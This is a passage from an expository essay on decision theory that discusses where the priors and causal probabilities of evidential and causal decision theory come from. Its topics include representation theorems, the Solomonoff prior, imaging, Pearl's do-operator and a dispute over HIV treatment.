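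The claim that the function describes the agent's actual credences is harder to defend. Lyle Zynda pointed out in 2000 that a belief function that breaks the laws of probability can describe the same preferences if we also change the rule for combining beliefs with utilities. For example, if we square all of the agent's probabilities, her credences in heads and tails fall from 0.5 to 0.25 each and no longer add up to 1. But if she also takes the square root of each credence before multiplying by utility, she makes exactly the same choices. Her preferences therefore give no reason to say that she has the probabilities rather than their squares.

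David Christensen tried to answer this kind of worry by proposing that an ideally rational agent prefers to stake a prize on whichever event she considers more probable. He argued that she would violate this principle if her credences differed from the function in the theorem. Weisberg reports that he and Christopher Meacham found this claim to be false. For example, squaring the probabilities leaves their order unchanged, so an agent whose credences were the squares of the theorem's probabilities would still stake the prize on the event she considers more probable.

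*Decision Theory without Representation Theorems* (Easwaran 2014) objects that the approach is backwards. People usually suppose that an agent has credences and utilities and ought to prefer the act with the higher expected utility. On the orthodox reading of Savage and Jeffrey, to have certain credences and utilities just is to have the preferences that match them. An agent therefore cannot go wrong by failing to maximise expected utility, because if her preferences disagree with the calculation, the calculation used credences or utilities she does not have.

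If we read an evidential agent's prior off all of her preferences, those include her preference for taking one box or two in Newcomb's problem. Saying that one-boxing maximises her expected utility then records her preference and gives her no reason for it. We might instead find her prior from her preferences about small everyday bets, and then apply it to the boxes. Easwaran considers a strategy like this but doubts that we could always divide her preferences in this way. He also asks why the preferences we used to find the prior should have authority over the others, rather than the reverse.

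Easwaran instead takes probabilities and utilities as given and derives requirements on preference from them. He starts with a restricted dominance principle and extends it with cases in which the agent ought to be indifferent. If she ought to prefer A to B and ought to be indifferent between B and C, she ought to prefer A to C. Consider three bets on a fair coin. A pays $3 on heads and $1 on tails, B pays $2 on heads and nothing on tails, and C pays nothing on heads and $2 on tails. A pays more than B however the coin lands. B and C offer the same prizes with the same probabilities, so it seems reasonable to be indifferent between them. The agent should therefore prefer A to C, although C pays more on tails. Easwaran builds an ordering from steps like these and, with some natural assumptions, recovers all the preferences of expected utility theory.

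Easwaran's construction supports the expected-utility rule without first assuming that the agent's preferences are consistent. But indifference between B and C depends on the coin being fair, and he doesn't try to explain where that probability comes from. He would like to start from credences justified by their accuracy, as Joyce proposed. Accuracy arguments build on a result of Bruno de Finetti's, which Weisberg also describes. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, and we measure her inaccuracy by squaring the distance of each credence from the truth (1 for what is true and 0 for what is false) and adding the squares. Her score is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would have scored 0.5 either way, which is better. De Finetti proved that for any credences that break the laws of probability, there are others that obey those laws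 and score better whatever happens. This is a reason to have a coherent prior, but it doesn't favour any particular one, since credences of 0.99 and 0.01 are just as coherent as 0.5 and 0.5.

### Rules for having no evidence

A rule for assigning probabilities without any evidence would pick out one coherent prior for everybody. The oldest candidate is the principle of indifference, which John Maynard Keynes named and criticised. Under this principle, alternatives should have equal probabilities if there is no known reason to favour one over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the example of a prize behind one of three doors, where assigning 1/3 to each door seems plainly right. It also reports a suspicion that the principle is circular. We hardly ever lack evidence altogether, so the principle mostly applies when the evidence for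 each alternative is balanced, and the obvious way to define "balanced" is that the evidence makes the alternatives equally probable.

The better-known difficulty is that the answer depends on how we divide up the possibilities. In an example the encyclopedia adapts from Bas van Fraassen, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. If we spread our credence evenly over lengths, the probability that a cube's side is at most half a foot is 1/2. The same cubes have faces of at most a quarter of a square foot, so if we spread our credence evenly over areas, the probability is 1/4. If we spread it evenly over volumes, the probability is 1/8. We know equally little about length, area and volume, so the principle supports all three answers, which contradict one another.

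An evidential agent could meet the same difficulty in Newcomb's problem if nobody told her the predictor's record. She might treat "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong" as equally likely, whichever choice she makes. The predictor's accuracy would then be 50%, just under the 50.05% that makes one-boxing worthwhile, so she would take both boxes. Or she might assume that the predictor does at least as well as a coin toss, and spread her credence evenly over accuracies from 50% to 100%. The average is 75%, so she would take one box.

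The physicist E. T. Jaynes replied that we should assign the same probabilities to problems in which we have the same knowledge. He proposed listing the changes that would turn a problem into an equivalent one, then looking for an assignment of probabilities that all of these changes leave unchanged. Sometimes there is exactly one, and the paradox disappears. But a prior for EDT must cover every problem, including those for which Jaynes's method gives no answer or several.

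An agent's ability to learn can also depend on which alternatives she treats as equally probable. Rudolf Carnap tried to derive probabilities from the structure of a language. Take a language with names for three swans and one predicate, "white". There are eight complete descriptions of the swans, since each is white or not. If all eight have the same probability, the probability that the next swan is white stays at 1/2 however many white swans the agent has seen. Carnap preferred to give equal weight to the four possible totals (no white swans, one, two or three) and to divide each total's weight equally among the descriptions that fit it. Under this rule, seeing one white swan raises the probability that another is white from 1/2 to 2/3. According to the encyclopedia, infinitely many other rules would also let her learn, and the resulting probabilities depend on which predicates the language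 has.

### The Solomonoff prior

In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed an approach that keeps Carnap's aim but replaces Carnap's simple languages with programs. Matolcsi (2026) summarizes it in *Probabilities are not the right concept*. The agent assumes that some computer program produces everything she observes. Before observing anything, she gives each program a weight of roughly 2^(−n), where n is its length in bits, so a 20-bit program gets about a thousandth of the weight of a 10-bit one. As observations come in, she discards the programs that would have produced something else and predicts with the rest.

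This prior expresses a preference for simple explanations as numerical weights. Suppose the sun has risen every day so far. A program in which it rises every day and one in which it stops rising on 1 June fit the record equally well until 1 June. But the second program needs extra code for the exception, so it starts with less weight, and the agent expects the sun to keep rising.

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Solomonoff's prior uses a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and infinitely many such machines exist. Matolcsi imagines a friend who says there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room. On an ordinary machine, a program for the known laws of physics plus an unexpected Bigfoot next door is long, so it gets a tiny weight. But on a machine with this Bigfoot built into its programming language, the program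 for the same hypothesis is very short. The friend could have reached 50% by correctly applying Solomonoff's rule to a strange machine.

Defenders answer that the choice of machine matters less as evidence accumulates. Any universal machine can imitate any other by first running a translating program. If the translator is 100 bits long, switching machines lowers a hypothesis's weight by a factor of at most about 2^100. This factor stays the same however much the agent observes, so with unlimited evidence the predictions converge. Matolcsi replies that he has to decide now, with limited evidence, whether to open the door. A factor of 2^100, or about 10^30, is more than enough to make Bigfoot likely.

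The appeal to convergence is weaker still for an agent that chooses its own observations, because it may never collect the evidence that would eventually correct a passive predictor's bad prior. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) for AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which combines a prior of Solomonoff's kind with the rule of maximising expected reward. A bad choice of machine can make AIXI follow almost any computable policy, including a poor one, for as long as it expects the policy to earn some minimum reward. The resulting prior gives great weight to environments in which the rewards stop for good once the agent departs from the policy. AIXI therefore never departs from it, and never finds out that the rewards would have continued.

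We can't settle the choice by picking the simplest machine, because comparing machines requires a standard of simplicity, which the machine was supposed to supply. In practice, people who apply the rule have ordinary programming languages in mind, which excludes a machine with Bigfoot built in. This seems reasonable, but judging these languages to be the sensible ones draws on experience of the world, and the prior was meant to come before all experience.

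Matolcsi raises two further problems that would remain even if everybody agreed on a machine. The first is that the prior gives zero probability to any universe that no program could produce. If a trustworthy alien civilisation announced that it had a device that solves problems no computer can, no evidence could convince the agent that this was true. The second is that many programs in the prior produce universes where advanced civilisations have reasons to simulate people like us. If enough of them do, most of the prior's weight on our present observations comes from simulations, and the agent's predictions depend on what the simulators want. Paul Christiano and others have argued that simulators could exploit this to influence decisions outside the simulation.

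No program can calculate the Solomonoff prior exactly. Matolcsi sets this problem aside, arguing that an uncomputable prior could still explain what probabilities are and that people could treat their estimates as guesses at it. The problem is more serious for anyone who wants EDT to be a complete procedure.

### The prior as a measure of caring

Dai had raised the problem of the machine years before. A prior ought to represent a state of total ignorance, but a prior based on a universal machine contains information about which machine its author picked, and nobody can say where that information came from. Dai (2009), in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, considers four views of what the weights on possible worlds might be:

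- Only one possible world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one the agent is in.
- Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each world is.
- All possible worlds are real, and the weights measure how much the agent cares about each of them.

Dai's main objection throughout is that any particular set of weights is arbitrary, because before observing anything, the agent knows nothing about how one world came to be real or how reality was divided among worlds. If all the worlds are real, she has no reason to think herself more likely to be in one than in another, yet she can't give them all the same weight. Dai considers the reply that evolution has built useful information into our genes. But if we trust our inborn expectations because evolution resembles a long process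 of learning from evidence, that process also had a starting point, and the same question applies to it.

He leans towards the view that the weights measure caring, because arbitrariness is less of a problem for values. We do not usually ask people to prove that they should love music more than food. The arithmetic permits this reading, since a standard theory of choice uses a world's probability only to multiply it by a utility. An agent who doubles a world's weight and halves every utility in it will choose as before, if she does not rescale the weights to add up to 1. Jeffrey's theory also fits this reading, since in the example of the good and bad worlds, the agent's preferences were consistent with her being either an even-handed pessimist or an optimist who strongly disliked the bad world.

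That is weaker support than it may seem. The example shows that preferences alone cannot separate belief from desire, but a critic can reply that other methods can, such as asking the agent which world she considers more likely. The example also doesn't let her pick any prior she likes, because only the priors in the family described by the formulas fit her preferences.

A reader of Dai's post asked why, if the prior is a matter of taste, one should not adopt a prior under which everything turns out as one wishes. A defender of Dai's view answered that thinking something does not make it so, and that people do not in fact care only about worlds in which they get what they want. The defender compared swapping people's actual weights for more flattering ones to changing one's utility function so that everything has infinite value. As a test, the defender imagined someone proving to you that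 all possible worlds are real and that you must choose according to which ones you care about. If you would go on living much as before, rather than put all your money into lottery tickets, then perhaps you already care more about simple worlds.

The reader granted that this was a good point but was not fully satisfied. He had tried wishful thinking when he was younger and had experienced failure. He took this as evidence that he lives in a world that behaves as a simplicity prior would predict. The caring view has trouble accommodating this inference, because if all possible worlds are real, some of them contain people with exactly his memories whose next wish comes true. An agent with Dai's weights can explain why she pays little attention to those worlds only by saying that she cares little about them.

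So the caring view still needs a justification, but the question changes from "why believe that the world is simple?" to "why care more about simple worlds?" Dai acknowledges that this may just add another hard problem about values, and that it may never be solved. The view does remove one difficulty, because an agent need not claim to have known something before she had any evidence. But it weakens criticism of other people's priors. Matolcsi wants to tell his friend that a 50% chance of Bigfoot is a mistake. On the caring view, if the friend has reasoned correctly from his own weights, Matolcsi can say at most that the friend cares about very odd worlds.

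The caring view also changes what EDT means. In Newcomb's problem, a conditional probability of 0.99 now means that 99% of the agent's concern for worlds in which she takes one box is for worlds in which the million is there. Someone with the same evidence who cared more about worlds in which the prediction fails could take both boxes without making an error. This is hard to accept, because the predictor's accuracy seems to be a matter of fact. The view fits UDT better, because UDT keeps its starting weights whatever the agent observes, and Dai counts this fit among the view's attractions.

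### Doing without a general prior

Matolcsi, who names Dai among his post's influences, draws a more radical conclusion. For the reasons given above, he rejects the idea that a formal prior could define probability. He has much more sympathy for defining probabilities by the bets a person would accept, but when he tries this, he finds that the answer keeps depending on what the person values.

Bets for money are an unreliable measure of credence because the value of money can depend on the event being bet on. Someone who thinks hyperinflation fairly likely may still refuse a bet that pays in dollars if hyperinflation happens, because the dollars would be worth little. Matolcsi therefore tries bets on experiences, and applies them to the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug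 makes her forget each waking. The puzzle is what her credence in heads should be when she wakes.

Each time she wakes, Beauty can choose between two bets. One gives her a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads, and the other gives her a piece if a random number generator produces a number below p. Her credence in heads is the value of p at which she is indifferent between them. If eating the same chocolate twice and forgetting it is twice as good as eating it once, p is 1/3. If the repetition adds nothing, only the chance of getting chocolate at least once matters. With the generator, that chance is p after heads and 1 − (1 − p)² after tails. Setting the average of these equal to the 1/2 chance she gets by betting on heads gives p ≈ 0.382. So Beauty's credence about a fair coin depends on how she values a repeated experience that she will not remember.

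Matolcsi's cleanest version of the bet replaces the chocolate with a happy planet that appears too far away for anything on Earth to affect it. The planet is worth the same with or without hyperinflation, so the bet gives a usable probability. But the bet also fails for the question of whether we live in a simulation, because it is unclear whether the planet would appear inside or outside the simulation.

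Matolcsi concludes that probabilities are useful for ordinary questions, such as whether to take an umbrella, assuming that the world is material and that we are not in a simulation. For stranger questions, he declines to give a probability and asks which decision is at stake. An evidential agent could follow this advice in most of life, but it would be harder in Newcomb's problem because, as Neal suggested, she might be the predictor's simulation. Matolcsi will not give a probability for that kind of question, but EDT needs one to calculate an expected utility.

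### How far each source makes EDT formal

EDT is still a schema, in the sense used earlier, under all of these sources, because they change only the prior that goes into its formula. The sources differ on the other standards of formality.

| Source of the prior | Observable inputs | Complete procedure | Justified inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Partly: choices reveal preferences, but several priors may fit them | No | Only the requirement of coherence, and only if the axioms are rational requirements |
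| Indifference | No: the agent must choose the alternatives | In simple cases, once she has chosen them | Disputed |
| Solomonoff's rule | No: the agent must choose a machine | No: the prior is exact but uncomputable | Disputed |
| Caring | Partly, through preferences | No | Only if basic values need no justification |

Preferences are the most observable source of a prior. But they cannot supply a complete procedure, because an agent who already had a full ranking of her acts would not need a decision theory. Solomonoff's rule comes closest to a complete procedure, since choosing one machine fixes every probability, and a programmer could approximate the result. The choice of machine remains a primitive of the theory. It is a much smaller primitive than a whole prior, but Leike and Hutter showed that a bad choice can still determine everything the agent does.

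## Where causal probabilities come from

A causal agent has the same difficulties with her prior as an evidential agent, and she also needs causal probabilities, which her credences in acts and outcomes do not determine. Since the 1970s, causal decision theorists have found several ways to construct these probabilities, but each relies on a further input that has to come from elsewhere.

### Probabilities of counterfactuals

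Gibbard and Harper's formula, which Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, describes as a now standard version of CDT, is in simplified notation

U(A) = Σ P(A □→ o) × U(o)

The counterfactual "A □→ *o*" means that if the agent were to do A, *o* would happen. In Newcomb's problem, Gibbard and Harper count "if I took one box, the million would be there" as true exactly when the million is already there, so its probability is the agent's credence *q* that the million is there. "If I took two boxes, the million would be there" has the same probability, so she takes both.

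To use the formula, we need to know when a counterfactual is true. Stalnaker proposed that "A □→ o" is true if *o* happens in the nearest possible world where the agent does A, meaning the one most like our own. Suppose the agent actually takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. In one world where she takes only the opaque box instead, it is still empty and the predictor has made a rare mistake. In another, the predictor is right as usual and the box holds the million, but the past is different. Gibbard and Harper need the first world to be nearer, because their formula would favour taking one box if the second were nearer.

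Ordinary English doesn't settle which is nearer. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man who is obsessive about getting eight hours of sleep and who got up at 8 a.m. today. It sounds true that if he had got up at 6 a.m., he would have gone to bed two hours earlier, although this changes the past to fit the present. The paper allows that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate a reading that keeps the past fixed. But if their reason is that acts don't cause earlier events, the stipulation presupposes the causal facts that the counterfactuals were meant to represent.

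Lewis tried to avoid this by ranking worlds without mentioning causes. On his account, a world is close to ours if it avoids large violations of our laws of nature and matches our history exactly for as long as possible. Theorists still have to decide how much each kind of similarity counts, and they judge the weights partly by whether familiar counterfactuals turn out true. In Leitgeb's (2012) probabilistic semantics, "if A, then B" can be true even if some relevant worlds have A without B, as long as these exceptions are not too widespread. The primitive would then be a probability measure instead of a similarity relation, and that measure would also need a source.

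The formula also fails when there is no fact about what would have happened. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, imagines paying $100 for a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If nobody tosses the coin, it may be true neither that you would have lost $99 nor that you would have lost $100. Both counterfactuals then get probability zero, so the bet has an expected utility of zero, the same as refusing it.

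### Partitions of causal hypotheses

Lewis and Skyrms dealt with the coin by letting their hypotheses specify chances instead of definite outcomes. Their theories use the formula that Joyce also gives, Σ P(K) × u(A, K), in which the dependency hypotheses K form a partition, a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. In Skyrms's version, each K is a full specification of the factors that the agent can't influence, and each C specifies factors that she may influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the formula as

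U(A) = Σ P(K) × [ Σ P(C | K and A) × u(C, K, A) ]

where the outer sum runs over the K's and the inner one over the C's. There is no explicit causal probability here, but we can extract one by adding up the weight that each C receives:

P_A(C) = Σ P(K) × P(C | A and K)

The ordinary conditional probability P(C | A) is the same sum with P(K | A) in place of P(K). So the evidential agent, unlike the causal agent, treats her act as evidence about which K is true.

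The smoking case shows what difference this makes. Suppose half the population smokes and half has the gene, including 87.5% of smokers and 12.5% of non-smokers. Cancer has a probability of 0.9 with the gene and 0.1 without it, whether or not a person smokes. Conditional on smoking, the probability of cancer is 0.875 × 0.9 + 0.125 × 0.1 = 0.8. The causal calculation uses the gene's frequency in the whole population, which gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Conditional on not smoking, the probability is 0.2, but the causal probability is still 0.5.

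These figures are causal only because the K's are the presence and absence of a gene that smoking can't change. The same formula gives other answers with other partitions. In Newcomb's problem, an agent might use "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong" as her K's, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The supposedly causal formula would then give the same figures as an evidential agent's calculation: $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking two.

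A causal theorist will object that the agent can influence whether the prediction is right, because the prediction has already been made and her choice now makes it right or wrong. This is a good objection, but we can make it only if we already know what her choice affects. Gibbard and Harper's formula is safer here because it uses the probability that the prediction would be right if she took one box, so it gives the usual causal answer even with these states. Sobel and Joyce found other formulas that give the same answer whichever partition is used. Their formulas evaluate outcomes on a causal supposition of the act, so causation enters there instead of through the choice of partition.

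Lewis and Skyrms also disagreed about what a K is. Lewis's Ks are made of counterfactuals, each stating what the chances would be if the agent did a certain act. Skyrms distrusted unanalysed counterfactuals because their meaning is ambiguous. He started from objective chances and the causally relevant factors outside the agent's influence, and used them to define the probability of a counterfactual. Gallow describes this as a disagreement over what to take as primitive and what to define. It need not affect any decision. Gallow proves that two partitions give the same expected utilities if one is a finer version of the other, each K combined with an act fixes the chances, and the agent's credences match those chances.

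### Moving probability between worlds

Sobel and Joyce constructed causal probabilities by a method called imaging. When an evidential agent conditions on an act A, she discards the worlds where she doesn't do A and scales up the rest in proportion. When a causal agent images on A, each discarded world passes its probability to worlds where she does A:

P_A(C) = Σ P(W) × W_A(C)

Here W ranges over the possible worlds, and W_A(C) is the share of W's probability that goes to worlds where A and C are both true. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent is equally likely to take one box or two, and the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever the agent chooses. If the probability of each two-box world moves to the one-box world with the same box contents, the result is as follows.

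| World | Prior | Conditional on one box | Imaged on one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, million there | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.5 |
| One box, nothing there | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Two boxes, million there | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Two boxes, nothing there | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

Imaging leaves the probability of the million at 0.5, but the formula permits other transfers. If each two-box world's probability moved to the one-box world where the predictor has the same record of success, the 0.495 in the bottom row would go to the top row. The imaged probability of the million would then be 0.99, and the agent would take one box.

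A rule about causal independence excludes that transfer. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, calls this rule the key feature of imaging. If the agent is certain that a state S is causally independent of her acts, then P_A(S) must equal P(S). So only an agent who already has causal beliefs can apply the rule. In Fusco's example, learning that I own a Rolex should make me think it more likely that I'm rich, but bringing it about that I own one makes me poorer, because Rolexes are expensive. I have to know this, and that Rolexes don't bring in an income, before imaging can move the probability that I'm rich in the right direction.

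Joyce also allows for cases in which there is no fact about what the chances would be. His causal probability then only has to lie between two bounds. Suppose an agent is 80% confident that C would have a chance of one half if she did A, and 20% confident that C would have no definite chance. Then P_A(C) must be at least 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and at most 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, and something else must settle the exact value.

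### Intervening on a graph

In Pearl's graph for the smoking case, arrows run from the gene to smoking and from the gene to cancer. The graph lets us write the joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of values, as a product with one factor for each variable given its direct causes:

P(gene, smoking, cancer) = P(gene) × P(smoking | gene) × P(cancer | gene)

Pearl writes the probability of cancer, if someone makes a person smoke, as P(cancer | do(smoking)). Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, explains that such an intervention cuts smoking off from its usual causes and forces it to take a particular value. In the formula, we delete the factor P(smoking | gene) and keep the others:

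P(cancer | do(smoking)) = Σ P(gene) × P(cancer | gene)

Summing over having and lacking the gene gives 0.5 again. This is Skyrms's formula with the gene as K, except that the graph determines which variable to use.

Changing the graph can change what CDT recommends. In a LessWrong discussion of EDT, one participant argued that perfect prediction is equivalent in practice to causation running backwards in time. On this view, the graph for Newcomb's problem should have an arrow from the agent's choice to the prediction. Pearl's method then gives a high probability to the million if the agent takes one box, so CDT recommends taking one box. Most causal theorists would reject this graph because the prediction came before the choice, but they can't use the do-operator to justify rejecting it, since the operator works equally well on either graph.

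Philosophers dispute whether these constructions always agree. Lewis thought that causal decision theorists "differ mainly in matters of emphasis and formulation". Rabinowicz, in *Letters from Long Ago*, recalls that he found this too conciliatory and argued against it in 1982. Gallow shows that the formulas of Gibbard and Harper, Lewis, Skyrms, Sobel and Joyce coincide under certain assumptions, chiefly that each act always has a determinate answer to what would result from it. Fusco, who also counts Skyrms's and Pearl's methods as forms of imaging, considers it an open question whether all the versions are equivalent.

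### Joyce's representation theorem

In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), Joyce proved a representation theorem for supposition in general, which applies to causal probabilities. Supposing an act means adopting, for the sake of argument, a probability function that gives the act probability 1. Conditioning on the act and imaging on it both produce such a function, so both are forms of supposition.

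Joyce starts with the agent's preferences under each supposition. As with Bolker's theorem, preferences alone leave a family of probability functions that fit equally well. Joyce therefore adds the agent's comparative beliefs, such as "supposing that I take one box, the million is more likely to be there than not". The functions differ on such comparisons, so a rich enough set of comparisons rules out all but one function. If the preferences and comparisons obey Joyce's axioms, they fix a single probability function for each supposition.

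The theorem does not require the suppositions to be causal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it yields either causal or evidential decision theory, depending on how one interprets the probabilities. Suppose two agents face Newcomb's problem. One thinks the million is equally likely whichever choice she supposes, while the other thinks it is far more likely on the supposition that she takes one box. Both can satisfy all the axioms, and the theorem then represents the first agent as causal and the second as evidential. If the second agent insists that she is thinking about what her choice would cause, her claim is consistent with the axioms.

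Joyce prefers subjunctive supposition, under which the probabilities are the agent's opinions about what would happen if she performed the act, because he thinks of decision-making as "an essentially subjunctive endeavor". This is a philosophical view about decisions, separate from the theorem. The theorem shows that causal opinions can be as coherent as evidential ones and gives a way to measure them, but it doesn't determine which causal opinions the agent should have.

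### "Mana from heaven"

In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky complained that CDT receives its whole counterfactual distribution "as mana from heaven", and he cited Joyce's book as the example. He argued that his own theory was at least an improvement because it specified more about how to compute the counterfactuals. He admitted that it was clearly incomplete in how it generated the causal graphs it needed.

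A defender of CDT can reply that causal beliefs come from science. A doctor who wants to know whether a drug cures an infection looks for a randomised trial, and she doesn't need a philosophical account of causation to be a good causal decision-maker. This is a good answer for most decisions, and it makes Yudkowsky's charge look unfair to versions of CDT based on Pearl's graphs, because researchers can test a causal graph by intervening on one of its variables and seeing what changes.

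The answer is less helpful in Newcomb's problem, where both sides could accept all the experimental results. Suppose that after the predictor fills the boxes, researchers toss a coin whose result the predictor could not have foreseen, and use it to decide whether each person takes one box or two. Those who take one box would find the million no more often than those who take two, which is good evidence that the choice does not cause the prediction. An evidential agent could accept this and still take one box. She would say that her own choice comes from her deliberation, which the predictor has studied, and not from a coin. Causal and evidential agents can therefore agree on which causal graph is right but disagree about whether to act on the interventional probability.

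Yudkowsky suggested another source. He called counterfactuals "non-observable constructs", which we can interpret in whatever way produces a decision theory that wins. One-boxers usually leave richer, so he wanted counterfactuals that recommend taking one box. But two-boxers don't accept this test of winning. They compare what an agent received with what she would have received from the same boxes had she chosen differently, and on that test two-boxing always wins. To choose between the tests, we need to decide what to hold fixed when we imagine a different choice, which is what the counterfactuals were supposed to tell us.

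### Deriving causes from correlations

If causation could be defined in terms of probability, CDT would need no primitive beyond the agent's prior. Some philosophers have also wanted to avoid causation because they find it obscure. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* says EDT has the advantage that we understand probabilistic independence much better than causal independence, and mentions that Bertrand Russell wanted to remove the word "cause" from philosophy.

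The simplest obstacle to such a definition needs only two variables. Suppose that in a town of 100 people, 40 exercise and sleep well, 40 do neither, 10 only exercise and 10 only sleep well. If X is exercising and Y is sleeping well, we can write the probability of both in two ways:

P(X) × P(Y | X) = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

P(Y) × P(X | Y) = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

The first product corresponds to a graph in which exercise causes good sleep (X → Y), and the second to one in which good sleep causes exercise (Y → X), perhaps by giving people more energy. Both graphs fit the town's records perfectly, but they differ in what they imply for someone who takes up exercise to sleep better. Her probability of sleeping well would be 0.8 on the first graph and 0.5, the rate for the town as a whole, on the second. Collecting the same kind of records from more people would not show which graph is right, because both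 would fit those records too.

With more variables, correlations can sometimes reveal the direction of an arrow, but only if we make further assumptions. The usual ones include:

- The causal Markov condition: given its direct causes, each variable is independent of everything that it doesn't affect.
- Faithfulness: the only independences in the data are those that follow from the graph, so no two effects happen to cancel out exactly.
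- Sufficiency: the variables we have measured have no common cause that we have left out.
- Time order: effects don't come before their causes.

Suppose a dead battery and an empty fuel tank are unrelated among cars in general but negatively related among cars that won't start, because finding a full tank in such a car makes a dead battery more likely. Under the first three assumptions, we can infer that both faults cause the car not to start, since no other arrangement of arrows among the three variables would produce this pattern.

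Other patterns fit several graphs. If *a* and *c* are related but become independent once we know *b*, the arrows might run from *a* to *b* to *c*, from *c* to *b* to *a*, or from *b* to both of the others. The smoking numbers have this pattern, so they fit both the graph in which the gene causes smoking and cancer and one in which smoking causes the gene, which causes cancer. In the second graph, the causal probability of cancer for a smoker is 0.8 instead of 0.5, and a causal agent would not smoke. We use time order rather than the correlations to reject this graph, since people have their genes before they start smoking.

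An experiment can distinguish between causal graphs that fit the same observational data. If researchers choose at random who exercises, good sleep can no longer be the cause of exercise, so any remaining relation between the two must come from the effect of exercise on sleep. But this inference relies on causal assumptions, for instance that the randomising device affects sleep only through exercise. It also assumes what statisticians call consistency, which means that making someone do what she would have done anyway leads to the same result. Consistency is a claim about counterfactuals, so inferring causes from data in this way also relies on counterfactuals. Pearl holds that causation is a primitive concept and that no statistical construction can replace it.

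### The HIV-treatment dispute

Defenders of CDT have turned the charge of unexplained primitives against EDT. In an argument on LessWrong, a participant who knew the statistics of causal inference challenged defenders of EDT to decide, from an imperfect dataset, whether to give a new HIV patient HAART, a combination of antiretroviral drugs. At the first stage, researchers had chosen at random which patients received HAART. Later, doctors measured each patient's vital signs and used them to decide whom to treat at the second stage. The patients' underlying health, which nobody had recorded, affected both their vital signs and their risk of death.

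An example with invented numbers shows why this is hard. Suppose that at the second stage the doctors treat 90% of patients with poor vital signs and 10% of those with good ones, with these results:

| | Poor vital signs after stage one | Deaths if vital signs were poor | Deaths if vital signs were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated at both stages | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Treated at neither stage | 60% | 70% | 20% |

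The first column covers all patients who had the same first treatment, and the other two cover those who also had the same second treatment. Most patients treated at both stages had poor vital signs, which was why doctors treated them again, and about 44% of that group died. Most patients treated at neither stage had good vital signs, and about 27% of that group died. An agent who compares these two conditional probabilities will conclude that HAART raises the risk of death.

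The right method in this case is the g-formula, which links interventions to observational data in the same way as Pearl's do-operator:

P(death | do(both treatments)) = Σ P(vital signs | first treatment) × P(death | both treatments, vital signs)

With treatment at both stages, this gives 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 26%. Without any treatment, it gives 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 50%, so HAART nearly halves the death rate. A cruder correction, which assumes half the patients in each group had poor vital signs, gives 30% and 45%. It understates the benefit because it ignores the improvement in vital signs caused by the first treatment.

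Every term in the g-formula is an ordinary conditional probability, so an evidential agent can calculate it. The challenger argued that she would have no reason to choose this combination of conditional probabilities over others. The justification for choosing it comes from the causal graph, which shows what affects the vital signs and where they fall between the two treatments. An evidential agent who uses the graph relies on CDT's primitive, and the challenger would therefore call her a causal agent.

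The main defender replied that the challenger was giving the evidential agent the wrong conditional probability. The agent is asking what will happen to this patient if she decides to give the drug after studying the data and seeing whatever vital signs are available, not how often patients die when a doctor treats them because their vital signs are poor. Given what she has observed, nothing hidden influences both her decision and the patient's health. Her decision is therefore no further evidence that the patient is very ill, and the conditional probability equals the causal one. The defender also imagined that half the records turned out to be about hamsters. Anyone would discard those records, because we know before looking at the data that hamsters are a poor guide to human survival. An evidential agent's prior likewise includes what she knows about medicine and about how doctors choose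 which patients to treat.

The challenger answered that the joint distribution can't determine which treatment is best, because two different graphs can imply the same distribution but different best treatments. This is true of the distribution of the recorded variables, but an evidential agent's prior covers much more than the dataset, including what will happen to the next patient when someone chooses the treatment in a new way. The two graphs for exercise and sleep give the same predictions about the town's existing habits but different ones about a person who starts exercising because she read a book on decision theory. An agent can have credences about that person without using a do-operator.

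Vassend thinks this kind of reply makes EDT too flexible. He says sophisticated versions of EDT copy causal reasoning by conditioning, in effect, on whatever would otherwise produce a misleading correlation. Ellery Eells's "tickle defence" is one example. If the gene makes people smoke by giving them a craving, an agent who notices her craving learns nothing more about her genes from deciding to smoke. Vassend argues that if defenders of EDT and CDT may justify their probabilities however they like, the two theories no longer differ. He adds that a complete theory should explain why one act is more rational than another, not only select the right one.

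The first of these arguments seems too strong. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor may know something about the agent's decision-making that she doesn't, so her choice remains evidence about the prediction even after she accounts for everything she has noticed. EDT then recommends one box and CDT recommends two, however carefully she has formed her beliefs. The second argument is harder to answer. A person writing down an evidential prior for the HIV case would almost certainly think about causes, and EDT offers her no substitute. Jeffrey left causal relations out of his theory for economy, and his formula is simpler, but an evidential agent needs to know as much about the disease, the drug and the doctors as a causal agent does to treat the patient correctly.

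## Why mathematical facts resist ordinary probability

Decision theorists usually expect an agent's prior and her causal probabilities to obey the probability axioms, however those probabilities are justified. The axioms require her to be certain of everything that follows from what she already accepts, so she has no freedom in assigning probabilities to a digit of pi, as she does with tomorrow's weather.

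### Why a coherent agent knows every theorem
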